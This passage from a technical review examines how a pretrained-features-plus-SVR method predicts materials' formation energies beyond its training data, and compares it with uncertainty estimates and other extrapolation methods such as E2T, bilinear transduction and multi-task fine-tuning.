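The kernel offers a likely reason. Consider SVR with one feature $x$ and two training points, a value of 0 at $x = 0$ and a value of 1 at $x = 1$. If the tolerance is zero and $C$ is large enough for an exact fit, the two coefficients are equal and opposite, and the prediction is:

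$$\hat{y}(x) = 0.5 + \frac{0.5}{1 - e^{-\gamma}}\left(e^{-\gamma (x-1)^2} - e^{-\gamma x^2}\right)$$

Far from both points, the two exponentials approach zero and the prediction returns to 0.5, the middle of the training range. The kernel width parameter $\gamma$ determines how far from the points this happens.

| $x$ | Straight line | SVR, $\gamma = 1$ | SVR, $\gamma = 0.1$ | SVR, $\gamma = 0.01$ |
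|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.78 | 1.73 | 1.97 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.51 | 1.89 | 2.85 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 1.13 | 4.19 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 4.37 |

With $\gamma = 1$, the prediction peaks near 1.08 and is falling by $x = 2$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, it follows the straight line reasonably well up to $x = 2$, peaks near 1.90 and then drops. Only the widest kernel continues the trend for several times the width of the training range. SVR with this type of kernel therefore has the same flaw that Sugiura and Mizoguchi criticize in neural networks, because its predictions revert to a constant far enough from the training data. They partly concede this by limiting their claim to materials that aren't too far from the training data. Ridge regression has no such limit, and its predictions for the alloys also extended well beyond the training range.

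A wide kernel also needs a large $C$, because $C$ limits the size of the coefficients. In the example, an exact fit needs coefficients of 0.79, 5.25 and 50.25 for the three values of $\gamma$. The researchers searched values of $C$ from 10 to 1,000, which allow fairly wide kernels.

Whether a real crystal counts as far away depends on the features. If the researchers scaled each feature to a variance of 1 and kept cuML's default $\gamma$, a direction with a tenth of the features' total variance would behave like the $\gamma = 0.1$ column, with $x$ measured in standard deviations. The prediction could then continue a trend along that direction for two or three standard deviations. Many of the difficult alloys have geometry far outside the 2018 data, and Matminer features that describe this geometry may place them too far away for the kernel to continue a trend. Their predictions would then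 fall back towards the middle of the range, much as CGCNN's did.

A material can also have an extreme property value without having extreme features. Suppose, as a simplification, that the host and the guest of a layered compound contributed independently to its formation energy. (In reality they also interact, for example by transferring charge.) An ordinary host with an ordinary guest has a value of 0, and an unusual host or an unusual guest adds 1. The training data contain the ordinary pair and the two pairs with one unusual member. The compound with both has a true value of 2, twice the highest in the training data, but it is only one step away from each of two training compounds. If $k = e^{-\gamma}$ is the similarity of two compounds one step apart, an exact SVR fit predicts:

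$$\hat{y} = \frac{2(1 + k)}{3 - k}$$

This gives 1.82 for $\gamma = 0.1$ and 1.04 for $\gamma = 1$, compared with 1.73 and 0.78 for a point one step beyond the data in the single-feature example. If the extreme-energy test includes compounds that behave roughly like this, they would help SVR without requiring it to extrapolate far.

### Which component produces the gain?

Sugiura and Mizoguchi ran several ablations, tests that remove or replace one part of a method to see how much it contributes. They conclude that pretrained features and a simple regressor are both essential, but their alloy results support the need for pretrained features much better than the need for a simple regressor. Replacing Matminer features with pretrained ones while keeping SVR reduced the error above the training range by 61%, from 2.262 to 0.881 eV/atom. Within the training range, the error fell by 37%, from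 0.240 to 0.151 eV/atom.

No experiment isolates the regressor in the same way. The step from CGCNN to SVR with Matminer features changes the features as well as the regressor, so the 19% reduction could come from either. The table shows the combinations with a published RMSE above the training range (in eV/atom):

| Features | SVR | Neural network layers |
|---|---|---|
| Matminer | 2.262 | – |
| Pretrained and frozen | 0.881 (three networks) | – |
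| Pretrained, then fine-tuned | – | 2.778 (CGCNN only) |

Replacing SVR with ridge regression made the formation energy results slightly worse, especially on the combined split of the layered compounds. This shows that the method doesn't depend on one particular regressor. But both regressors are simple, so the comparison can't show that simplicity is necessary.

Sugiura and Mizoguchi also tried each network alone and in pairs. Single networks did reasonably well on the random split of layered compounds. On the combined split and the later alloys, predictions became more robust as they added networks. They interpret this as a benefit of complementary descriptions, but one network could also be much better than the others. DimeNet++ is the obvious candidate, since it uses both distances and angles, and the alloys with the worst predictions have unusual geometry.

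The closest thing to a fair test of freezing in these experiments is the comparison between a frozen CGCNN with SVR and the same CGCNN after fine-tuning. Both have the same architecture and pretraining, although the frozen version still averages four fitted models and uses a different regressor. The supplement plots the frozen version's predictions for the later alloys, but Sugiura and Mizoguchi discuss the plot only as evidence that three networks beat one. They don't discuss how much of the reduction in error from 2.778 to 0.881 the single frozen network achieves. If it achieved most of the reduction, freezing would explain much of the improvement, whereas an error still above 2 would suggest that the other two networks were responsible.

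On present evidence, good pretrained features are clearly important, and freezing probably helps preserve them. Some end-to-end networks can also predict values outside their training range, and among the simple regressors, only ridge regression is naturally able to extrapolate fully.

OC20 may also have suited the alloys unusually well. In the alloys that ALIGNN predicted worst, atoms have few near neighbours, at very uneven distances. Atoms at the surface of a slab also lack some of their neighbours, and OC20 contains huge numbers of them. The three networks may therefore have learned to describe such surroundings before they processed any of these alloys. CGCNN started with the same advantage, but fine-tuning on about 1,700 mostly ordinary alloys could have weakened it in the way Kumar and colleagues describe. Nobody has tested this explanation, but one test would be to repeat the experiment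 with networks pretrained only on ordinary bulk crystals and see whether the gain shrinks.

Two of the empty cells in the table would take little work to fill, since neither needs new DFT calculations. The first is frozen features with neural network layers on top. Gupta and colleagues built such a model with 17 layers, but their main tests used random splits. If such a model came close to 0.881 on the alloys, the simple regressor would be convenient but would not be a cause of the gain. The findings of Xu and colleagues make this result quite possible. The second is SVR fitted to the features of the fine-tuned CGCNN. An error that stayed near 2.778 would mean that fine-tuning had damaged the features themselves, whereas a large drop would mean that the problem was in the network's last layers.

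## Where does it fail, and can this be known in advance?

The Tokyo method's most noticeable errors on the unseen-host test were for two groups of compounds, those with yttrium oxide sheets (Y₂O₂) and those based on graphite. Sugiura and Mizoguchi use these failures to distinguish two kinds of extrapolation. Continuous extrapolation extends a trend the model has learned, for example to more extreme energies or to new combinations of similar elements. Discontinuous extrapolation is a jump to bonding, electronic structure or atomic surroundings with few examples in the training data. They say their method works well for continuous extrapolation but poorly for discontinuous extrapolation.

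The two researchers don't report separate errors for the graphite and Y₂O₂ compounds, but the published figures imply an upper limit. Graphite supplies 240 compounds and Y₂O₂ presumably 48, together about 16% of a test set of roughly 1,800. If every other prediction were perfect, the RMSE for these 288 compounds would be $0.099/\sqrt{0.16}$, or about 0.25 eV/atom. If the other predictions were as accurate as on the random split, it would be about 0.21 eV/atom, almost the same as the 0.205 eV/atom on the extreme-energy split, which the researchers present as successful continuous extrapolation. The graphite and yttrium errors therefore stand out mainly because the rest of the unseen-host test is fairly easy.

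### Yttrium and lithium

Yttrium is one of the 55 elements in OC20's slabs, so the networks processed it during pretraining. But the layered dataset has very few yttrium compounds, and holding back the Y₂O₂ host removes dozens of them. The regressor then has little or no data for learning how yttrium affects formation energy.

By contrast, the method predicts lithium compounds well even though OC20 contains no lithium. Lithium is one of the 48 guests, so it occurs in 188 compounds, and about 150 of them remain for training when a fifth of the hosts are set aside for testing. Beryllium, magnesium, barium, francium, radium, fluorine, bromine and iodine are also absent from OC20, and Sugiura and Mizoguchi report accurate predictions for them where the training data had enough examples.

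A network can describe an element it has never processed. In the standard versions of SchNet and DimeNet++, every element has a starting list of numbers that training adjusts. OC20 contains no lithium, so training on it leaves lithium's list more or less random. But the list is the same in every lithium compound, so it still works as a label, and 150 examples are enough for the regressor to learn which energies go with it.

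Sugiura and Mizoguchi conclude that examples in the target data can make up for an element's absence from pretraining, but that pretraining can't make up for a lack of those examples. This is plausible, but they compare lithium, a guest, with yttrium, which is part of a host, and none of the four splits deliberately holds back a guest element. A fairer test would remove all 188 lithium compounds from training, then do the same with sodium, which, unlike lithium, is in OC20. If pretraining helps with elements missing from the target training data, the model should do better on sodium.

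Y₂O₂ may also be unusual electronically. In the known compound Y₂O₂Bi, the Y₂O₂ sheets give electrons to the bismuth between them, leaving each Y₂O₂ unit with a charge of +2 by ordinary charge counting. In LiCoO₂, by contrast, the cobalt oxide takes electrons from the lithium. Sugiura and Mizoguchi class Y₂O₂ as a rare element in a typical electronic state. That may be right if enough other hosts in the dataset also give up electrons, but they don't show this.

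### Graphite

Sugiura and Mizoguchi attribute the errors to graphite's electrons. Each carbon atom in a sheet bonds to three neighbours, and its fourth outer electron spreads over the whole sheet. Graphite is the only neutral host in the layered dataset. The others are mostly ionic, with electrons that stay closer to particular atoms. Carbon is common in both datasets, in OC20's slabs and molecules and in the layered dataset's carbides. But few stable bulk solids have electrons like graphite's, so even a much larger general database might contain few useful examples.

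However, graphite is also the only host of its structural type, so its flat, one-atom-thick sheets are as different from the training data as its electrons are. Hexagonal boron nitride could help separate the two explanations, because it has the same honeycomb sheets but much less mobile electrons. If a model trained without either material also failed on boron nitride, the shape of the sheets would be the likelier cause.

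Errors of this kind may take fairly little computation to correct. An error in the part of the formation energy that comes from the empty host would shift the predictions for all 48 of a parent's compounds in the same direction. A single DFT calculation on the empty host might then reveal much of the error. The preprint doesn't give the direction of the errors, so it's unclear how well this would work for graphite or Y₂O₂.

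### The four design rules

From these cases Sugiura and Mizoguchi derive four rules for anyone using the method:

1. Make sure that the target data include enough examples of the elements of interest.
2. Don't expect pretraining on one property to teach the energetics of a very different one. Adsorption energies mostly provide knowledge of structure.
3. Check whether the new materials' electronic structure continues what is in the training data. Jumps from ionic to neutral hosts, or from localised to spread-out electrons, are risky.
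4. Add training examples where they are missing, whether of a rare element or of a common element in a rare electronic state.

The first and fourth rules give a chemist something definite to do, but neither includes a number, so it is unclear whether "enough" means five yttrium compounds or fifty. According to the preprint's introduction, targeted examples substantially improve predictions in the discontinuous cases, but the preprint describes no experiment that adds them. The random split supports this claim indirectly, because it keeps most compounds of every host in the training data and the overall error is low.

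The third rule is harder to apply. Any chemist would recognise graphite as unusual, but working out the electronic structure of an unfamiliar compound may require the DFT calculation that the model is supposed to replace.

None of the rules covers geometry, although the definition of discontinuous extrapolation includes unfamiliar atomic surroundings. This omission is serious because unusual geometry distinguished the alloys that earlier models predicted worst. A chemist who checked only elements and electronic structure might well have judged those alloys safe to predict. Yet the Tokyo method's RMSE for alloys above the training range was at least three times its highest possible value for graphite and Y₂O₂.

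### What supports the claim in the release?

Europa Press reported that researchers can identify the method's limits before they trust a model. Wanjek reported Mizoguchi's more modest statement that there are still limits to overcome.

The preprint offers little support for the stronger version, because Sugiura and Mizoguchi picked out the two groups only after seeing the errors. Almost any badly predicted group of materials will have something unusual about it in hindsight. To show that the distinction can predict errors, they would have needed to classify new materials as continuous or discontinuous before checking the errors. They don't report doing this. They also give no numerical measure for the classification and don't apply it to the worst errors among the alloys or in the Fermi energy tests.

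The method doesn't yet provide uncertainty estimates, which the researchers list as future work and say "would enable principled identification of extrapolation boundaries". For now, a user can hold back each family of compounds from training in turn and see which ones the model predicts badly, but this only covers families already in the data.

### When is a test really extrapolation?

Other researchers have tried to define which materials are unfamiliar before looking at the model's errors. *Can machine learning identify the next high-temperature superconductor?* (Meredig, Antono and colleagues, 2018) introduced leave-one-cluster-out testing, which groups materials into clusters by their features and tests the model on each cluster after training it on the others. Meredig and colleagues also compared models with a nearest-neighbour benchmark, which copies the value of the most similar known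 material. A model that can't beat this benchmark has learned little of use. They found that conventional tests overestimate how well models do in materials discovery, and that the results depend strongly on the problem and on how the data were sampled.

Omee, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Structure-Based Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Materials Property Prediction*, extended this to eight graph networks and three datasets from MatBench, a standard collection of prediction tasks. They described each crystal with 1,024 numbers and made hard test sets in five ways. One left out clusters, and the other four picked materials with unusual structures or rare property values, either singly or with their nearest neighbours. The table gives the lowest mean absolute error among the eight networks on two of the datasets, with the best MatBench result on random splits for comparison.

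| Test materials | Refractive index | Shear modulus (log₁₀ GPa) |
|---|---|---|
| Random, best MatBench result | 0.271 | 0.067 |
| A whole cluster | 0.514 (CGCNN) | 0.059 (CGCNN) |
| Unusual structures with neighbours | 0.601 (CGCNN) | 0.050 (CGCNN) |
| Single unusual structures | 0.989 (CGCNN) | 0.085 (ALIGNN) |
| Rare values with neighbours | 0.396 (DeeperGATGNN) | 0.063 (ALIGNN) |
| Single rare values | 0.251 (ALIGNN) | 0.045 (ALIGNN) |

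On average the networks did worse on these tests than on random splits, and Omee and colleagues conclude that current networks generalise poorly. But for shear modulus, the best network had a lower error than the MatBench record in four of the five tests meant to be harder. This comparison favours the networks, because the best of eight was picked afterwards, but it still suggests that some of these tests weren't very hard.

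CGCNN, the network that Sugiura and Mizoguchi compared their method with, came first in five of the ten tests, ahead of much newer networks. This suggests it is a stronger baseline than its age implies, but the finding isn't stable. When Tan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification*, formed clusters from the surroundings of individual atoms instead, CGCNN's error for shear modulus was 0.359, nearly four times the best network's 0.096.

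*Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, which Kangming Li and colleagues published in *Communications Materials* in 2025, provides the most direct evidence that many such tests measure interpolation. When the researchers left every compound of one element out of the training data, ALIGNN still reached an R² above 0.95 for 85% of the elements in the Materials Project, and XGBoost did so for 68%. A model can often predict the properties of an element's compounds without training on any of them, provided that it describes elements by properties they share, such as electronegativity. This fits the exception that Sugiura and Mizoguchi allow for elements similar to well-represented ones, but shows how broad that exception is.

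To check which materials were really unfamiliar, Li's group flattened the models' features onto a two-dimensional map and measured how densely the training materials covered the area around each test material. Well-covered areas contained 92% of the materials with five or more elements, even though the models were trained on simpler ones. The share was 76% for magnesium compounds and only 13% for oxygen compounds. ALIGNN's R² was above 0.9 for some of the oxygen compounds inside the covered areas and close to 0 for those outside.

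The worst failures were for hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, and they had chemical rather than structural causes. Adding the wrong kind of training data made some of them worse. In one database, increasing the training set from 10,000 to a million materials without hydrogen raised the error for hydrogen compounds fivefold. But the errors were partly systematic. ALIGNN predicted energies that were too high for both hydrogen and oxygen compounds, but its predictions correlated with the true values at 0.7 and 0.9 respectively, so it could still rank candidates reasonably well.

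This kind of map could make the distinction between continuous and discontinuous extrapolation measurable. Sugiura and Mizoguchi already have the feature vectors, so they could check, without new DFT calculations, whether graphite and Y₂O₂ lie outside the covered areas.

### Distance as a warning

A user doesn't need the flat map, which can distort distances. The density of the training data around a new crystal can be estimated directly from its feature vector $x$:

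$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K(x_i, x)$$

This is the average similarity between the new crystal and the $n$ training crystals. With the same kernel as the SVR, it would take little extra computation, because the program calculates most of these similarities anyway. A low average would also be a natural warning, since SVR predictions approach a constant when all the similarities approach zero.

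*A Simple and Scalable Kernel Density Approach for Reliable Uncertainty Quantification* (Willimetz and Grajciar, 2025) presents a faster version for large datasets that shortens the feature vectors, uses only the nearest neighbours and needs no extra model. The review *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) describes earlier work in which density in feature space correlated with the errors of models that predict the forces between atoms. The density also agreed well with the spread in predictions among several models trained on different parts of the data.

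At least one search for extreme materials already uses such a cutoff. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) concerns the work function, the energy needed to remove an electron from a surface. The researchers set their distance limit where the RMSE reaches about half the spread of the property's values. Beyond that limit, predictions were less accurate and the model's uncertainty estimates less reliable. A comparable ratio for the Tokyo method is its RMSE on the later alloys divided by the standard deviation of the 2018 alloys' formation energies. This ratio is 0.48 within the training range, just inside such a limit, and 2.8 above the range.

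### Disagreement between models

If several models fit the known data equally well but predict different values for a new crystal, the data don't determine the correct value. The Tokyo method already averages four SVR models, so their spread could be reported without training any more. The spread might be a poor warning of error, though, because the four models use the same features and any two of them share two thirds of their training data. Far from the data, each model's prediction also returns to a constant near the middle of the training range, so the four predictions could be close together and all wrong.

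Models that fail in different ways are more useful, as ALIGNN and XGBoost were on the later alloys. Sugiura and Mizoguchi could try something similar by fitting a separate regressor to each of their three networks. They could also compare the predictions of SVR and ridge regression for each crystal. They fitted both regressors but don't report making this comparison. Ridge continues a trend indefinitely and SVR doesn't, so the gap between their predictions should tend to widen as a crystal gets further from the training data.

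### Gaussian process variance

A Gaussian process is a close relative of SVR that gives each prediction a standard deviation. With a kernel like the one above and no noise in the data, its variance is:

$$\sigma^2(x) = 1 - k(x)^{\top} K^{-1} k(x)$$

Here $k(x)$ lists the similarities between the new crystal and the training crystals, and $K$ is the table of similarities among the training crystals. The variance is zero for a crystal in the training set and rises to 1 (in units set by the user or fitted to the data) for a new crystal that resembles none of them.

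For the two training points in the earlier SVR example (0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$), a Gaussian process with the same kernel and an assumed average of 0.5 makes exactly the same predictions as SVR. With $\gamma = 0.1$, and a straight line as the truth, the results are:

| $x$ | True value | Prediction | Size of the miss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
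| 2 | 2 | 1.73 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.89 | 1.11 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.13 | 3.87 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 9.50 | 1.00 |

The standard deviation rises quickly outside the training data, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (2025) also illustrates. At $x = 2$ it is about as large as the actual error, but it then levels off at 1 while the error keeps growing. It can therefore flag predictions outside the data but can't estimate how wrong they might be. Once the kernel settings are fixed, the variance depends only on where the training crystals lie, not on their energies, so it is another measure of distance from the training data.

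Replacing SVR with a Gaussian process would be feasible for datasets of a few thousand crystals. A Bayesian version of ridge regression would take even less computation, and its standard deviation keeps growing with distance from the training data instead of levelling off.

### How well do such warnings work on real materials?

Recent tests are mostly discouraging. Tan and colleagues trained 12 networks on 1,375 tests with unfamiliar materials and measured how well three uncertainty estimates ranked the networks' actual errors. The first uses dropout, which switches off a random tenth of the units in a late layer. They repeated each prediction 50 times and took the variance, which requires less computation than an ensemble. In the second, called evidential regression, the network learns to output an uncertainty. The third combines the two. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the largest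 uncertainties always went with the largest errors, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Property | Dropout | Evidential | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Shear modulus | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Formation energy of perovskites | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Band gap | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Energy to peel off a single layer | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Superconducting transition temperature | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

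For formation energy, the property that matters most here, the best correlation is 0.22. Discarding the most uncertain predictions would remove somewhat more bad ones than discarding at random, but many would remain.

Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *MOOD*, tested distance and density warnings on frozen features from ALIGNN and the three types of network in the Tokyo method. They left out groups such as carbides, halides or cubic crystals, then measured how well 15 detectors distinguished the left-out materials from familiar ones. They scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random left-out material as stranger than a random familiar one. The best detector averaged 0.531, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

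This poor result is probably partly because many of the left-out groups weren't truly unfamiliar. The networks' error was higher for the left-out group than for other materials in only 153 of the 264 combinations of network, property and group. Among those 153, the best detector's score rose by about 0.18 each time the ratio between these two errors doubled. Yu and colleagues also checked whether discarding the materials the detectors rated strangest removed the worst predictions. On a scale where random discarding scores 0 and perfect discarding scores 1, the detectors scored between 0.14 and 0.37.

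Yu and colleagues trained classifiers with the correct labels to see whether the features contained any sign of the left-out group. The classifiers averaged about 0.60 for refractive index and shear modulus, but did no better than guessing for bulk modulus, vibration frequencies and the formation energy of perovskites. The shear and bulk modulus datasets contain the same crystals, so training on different properties seems to have preserved different information. If the features don't contain what makes a material unusual, it can't be detected by any distance measure, ensemble or Gaussian process that relies on them.

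The Tokyo features might do better because they come from pretraining on OC20, whereas training on the target property may discard details that the target doesn't need. Yu and colleagues have released their code, so anyone with the layered dataset could run the same detectors on the OC20 features and check whether the detectors flag graphite and Y₂O₂ before looking at any formation energies.

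## What other ways are there to predict beyond the data?

A warning lets a chemist discard a bad prediction but doesn't supply a better one. Several other groups have tried to improve the predictions themselves. Their methods differ mainly in their source of knowledge about unfamiliar materials, which may be artificial extrapolation tests, comparisons between pairs of materials, quantum-mechanical calculations, or much more pretraining data.

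### Training on artificial extrapolation tests

In ordinary training, a network only has to predict materials that resemble the rest of its training data. Noda, Wakiuchi and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Extrapolative Predictions of Material Properties through Learning to Learn*, made the training task harder. Their method, extrapolative episodic training (E2T), works as follows:

1. The researcher divides the training materials into groups, such as classes of polymer.
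2. The program picks a material from one group and hides its property value.
3. It picks a few dozen other materials, mostly or entirely from other groups, and keeps their values visible. These form the support set.
4. It predicts the hidden value from the support set and adjusts the network to reduce the error.
5. It repeats this with new picks until at least 90,000 rounds have passed without improvement.
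6. To predict a new material, it uses the whole training set as the support set.

The prediction comes from kernel ridge regression, a close relative of SVR. Leaving out a constant term, it is:

$$\hat{y}(x) = k(x)^{\top}(K + \lambda I)^{-1}\, y$$

Here $k(x)$ lists the similarities between the new material and the support set, $K$ is the table of similarities within the support set, $y$ lists the support set's property values, $\lambda$ limits how closely the formula fits those values, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The program calculates the similarities from features that the network supplies.

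E2T therefore ends in a simple regressor, as the Tokyo method does, but it trains the network and the regressor together, end to end. If such training always ruined extrapolation, E2T should extrapolate poorly.

Noda and colleagues first tested E2T on 69,480 polymers in 20 classes, with property values from molecular simulations. They trained it on 19 classes and predicted the specific heat and refractive index of the twentieth. E2T beat an ordinary network on most classes and was never significantly worse. It didn't notably improve specific heat predictions for three classes, including polyanhydrides and polyphosphazenes, but it clearly improved refractive index predictions for those two. The researchers looked for a cause in the polymers' structures and property values but found none.

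Their other test used 1,345 hybrid perovskites, which are crystals that combine an organic molecule with a metal and a halogen and are of interest for solar cells. In one task they held back every compound with both germanium and fluorine, and in the other every compound with both lead and iodine. The germanium-fluorine compounds have unusually high band gaps and the lead-iodine compounds have unusually low ones, so the tasks combine unfamiliar chemistry with extreme values. The table gives the average RMSE over 30 runs, in electronvolts.

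| Model | Germanium and fluorine | Lead and iodine |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, several final layers | 0.427 | 0.213 |
| Ordinary network, one linear final layer | 0.361 | 0.207 |
| ANE, an earlier method for extrapolation | 0.336 | 0.214 |
| E2T | 0.301 | 0.193 |
| Ordinary network trained on all groups | 0.244 | 0.168 |

E2T's error is 17% lower than the better ordinary network's on the first task and 7% lower on the second. Noda and colleagues write that E2T "overwhelmingly surpassed" conventional learning, which is too strong for a 7% gain. The last row shows roughly what a model can achieve when its training data include the missing group. E2T closed about half of the gap to that level on one task and just over a third on the other.

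The first two rows are also relevant to the Tokyo argument, because both networks were trained end to end and the one with the simpler final layer did better, at least on the germanium task. The results varied considerably between runs, but they suggest that a simple final step can help even without frozen features.

The Institute of Statistical Mathematics' *AI That Masters Predictions Beyond Existing Data* (2025) reports an improvement in almost all of more than 40 tasks. Of the preprint's 42 tasks, 40 involve predicting the same two polymer properties, each for 20 classes of polymer. The evidence therefore covers many kinds of polymer but only three properties. The institute also acknowledges that E2T performed worse than a model trained on the full data, and so did not reach "ultimate extrapolative capability".

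E2T may be most useful once a few measurements from the new group exist. After further training on at most 500 polydienes, it predicted specific heat for this group as well as an ordinary network whose training data included 1,047 polydienes. E2T doesn't require a pretrained network, but its data must divide into many meaningful groups. It also has to keep its training data in memory, and the matrix calculation gets slower as the support set grows.

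### Predicting from differences

Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns*, start from a material whose property is already known and predict what happens when it changes. The known material is the anchor. Their method, bilinear transduction, uses this formula:

$$\hat{y} = f(x - x_{\text{an}}) \cdot g(x_{\text{an}})$$

The vectors $x$ and $x_{\text{an}}$ describe the new material and the anchor. One small network, $f$, turns the difference between the vectors into a list of numbers, and another, $g$, does the same for the anchor. The program then multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results.

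A one-variable example shows how this can go beyond the training range. Suppose the property equals $x$, and the training data cover $x = 1$, 2 and 3. Pairs of training points differ by up to 2. A new point at $x = 5$ is outside the data, but it equals the anchor 3 plus a difference of 2, both of which occur in training. With $f = (1,\ x - x_{\text{an}})$ and $g = (x_{\text{an}},\ 1)$, the formula gives the correct value, $3 + 2 = 5$. The anchor 3 and the difference 2 never occur together in training, but the formula can combine them because the method learns each part separately.

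For real materials, the program picks an anchor whose difference from the new material resembles a difference between two training materials. To predict the stiffness of B₄ReU, for example, it chose BiHoPd. The training data contained a similar pair, B₄ReTh and BiDyPd, with thorium in place of uranium and dysprosium in place of holmium. The approach assumes that similar changes in composition cause similar changes in a property.

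Segal and colleagues held back the 5% of materials with the highest values in each of 12 datasets of solids and four of molecules. The abstract reports that transduction improved the true positive rate, the share of these extreme materials that a model recognises as extreme, by a factor of 3 for solids and 2.5 for molecules. Averaging the published rates shows what these factors mean:

| Share of extreme materials recognised | Strongest earlier model | Transduction |
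|---|---|---|
| Solids, average of 12 tasks | 6% | 18% |
| Molecules, average of 4 tasks | 11% | 28% |
| Molecules without hydration energy, average of 3 tasks | 13% | 11% |

Even with its threefold gain, the method still misses more than four fifths of the extreme solids. For molecules, the whole gain comes from one dataset of 643 hydration energies (the energy released when a molecule dissolves in water), where the rate rose from 6% to 78%. On the other three tasks together, the earlier model did slightly better.

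A model can underestimate a material's property value and still rank the material near the top. Segal and colleagues also measured how many of each model's top candidates were truly among the best. For solids, this share averages 31% for transduction and 16% for the best earlier model.

CrabNet, a network that uses only a material's chemical formula, had a lower error than transduction on familiar materials in all 12 solid tasks. For one set of bulk moduli (a measure of stiffness under pressure), its error was 10.2 gigapascals, compared with 19.4 for transduction. On the extreme materials, transduction had the lower error, at 45.8 gigapascals compared with 57.8 for CrabNet. A chemist would do better to use CrabNet for familiar materials, although Segal and colleagues call their method a strong predictor "both in and out of distribution".

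The same tests give little evidence that simple regressors are inherently able to extrapolate. Ridge regression on fixed descriptions of composition had an error of 151 gigapascals on those extreme bulk moduli, almost three times CrabNet's. Sugiura and Mizoguchi also got a poor result from SVR with Matminer features.

Transduction needs no pretraining, and Segal and colleagues used it on a dataset as small as 312 steels. But their version for solids uses only chemical formulas, so it can't distinguish diamond from graphite. It also trains on pairs of materials, and about 5,700 materials make 16 million pairs. Transduction could use other inputs, including the Tokyo method's frozen feature vectors, which describe structure as well as composition.

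### Quantities from quantum chemistry

Another University of Tokyo group relied on physics instead of pretraining to predict properties measured in the laboratory (Shimakawa, Kumada and Sato, 2024, *Extrapolative prediction of small-data molecular property using quantum mechanics-assisted machine learning*). According to the university's press release, datasets of such properties often have 500 entries or fewer, too few for most neural networks.

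Their method has three steps. The researchers first calculate a set of quantum-mechanical quantities for each molecule, such as how tightly it holds its electrons. Next they record, as ones and zeros, which chemical categories the molecule belongs to. Finally they fit a linear formula that includes products of the two. In simplified form:

$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_k w_k q_k + \sum_k \sum_m u_{km}\, q_k c_m$$

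Here $q_k$ is a calculated quantity, $c_m$ is 1 if the molecule belongs to category $m$ and 0 otherwise, and $b$, $w_k$ and $u_{km}$ come from fitting. The products let the same quantity have a different effect in each category. If $w$ were 2 for some quantity and $u$ were 3 for alcohols, a one-unit increase would raise the prediction by 5 for an alcohol and by 2 for other molecules. Within each category the relationship is still a straight line, so it continues beyond the training range.

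Shimakawa and colleagues compared their model with conventional ones on 12 properties of organic compounds, using about 100 to 12,000 measurements for each property. The conventional models became much less accurate when structures or property values fell outside the training data, especially with small datasets. The new model extrapolated best in both cases. The researchers attribute its success with new structures to the quantum calculations and its success with extreme values to the linear formula.

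This approach divides the work much as the Tokyo method does, but uses calculated quantities instead of network features. Sugiura and Mizoguchi object that models of this type need inputs designed for each problem. That objection is weaker here, because one set of calculations served all 12 properties, and the group has published the results for about 26,000 molecules. But those molecules are organic, and crystals would need a different set.

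Every molecule outside the published set needs its own quantum calculation. That is worthwhile for a property the calculation can't give directly, like toxicity. It makes little sense for a crystal's formation energy, because the DFT calculation that gives the inputs would usually give the answer too.

A network can also learn to approximate such inputs. *How to predict the behavior of molecules from scant data* (Chandler, 2026) describes a model pretrained to predict about 1,600 standard descriptors for a million molecules, though it was designed for scarce data rather than extrapolation. Sugiura and Mizoguchi suggest adding electronegativities, ionic radii and oxidation states to their network features, which might help with hosts like Y₂O₂.

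### Fine-tuning without forgetting

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) challenge freezing most directly, in *Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models*. They agree with Sugiura and Mizoguchi that ordinary fine-tuning damages pretrained features. To prevent this, they keep training the whole network on its old task as well as the new one.

They began with DPA-3.1-3M, a graph network pretrained to predict energies and forces on 31 DFT datasets of molecules and materials. Multi-task fine-tuning gives the network two sets of final layers. One is new and predicts the target property. The other comes from pretraining and continues to predict energies and forces. Training reduces a combined error:

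$$L = L_{\text{property}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{energies and forces}}$$

The second term penalises any change to the features that makes the network worse at its old task, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The features can still adapt to the new property in ways that don't harm performance on the old task.

Zhang and colleagues compared this with ordinary fine-tuning and with frozen features, using eight properties of small organic molecules. They held back molecules with rare property values, mostly at the extremes. The table shows the average change in error compared with a network trained from scratch.

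| Strategy | Familiar values | Extreme values |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17.8% lower | 5.6% lower |
| Frozen features, new final layers | 37% higher | 7.8% lower |
| Multi-task fine-tuning | 17.3% lower | 17.1% lower |

Freezing did slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning on extreme values but much worse on familiar ones. Zhang and colleagues explain that a network trained on energies and forces doesn't produce the right features for properties such as the energy levels of electrons, so the network has to change.

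But a single property, heat capacity, worsens the average result for frozen features. Their error on it was about 40% higher than with training from scratch. Without heat capacity, frozen features would have reduced the error on extreme values by about 15% on average, compared with 19% for multi-task fine-tuning and 6% for ordinary fine-tuning. They also had the lowest error of the three strategies on two of the eight properties, one of them by a wide margin.

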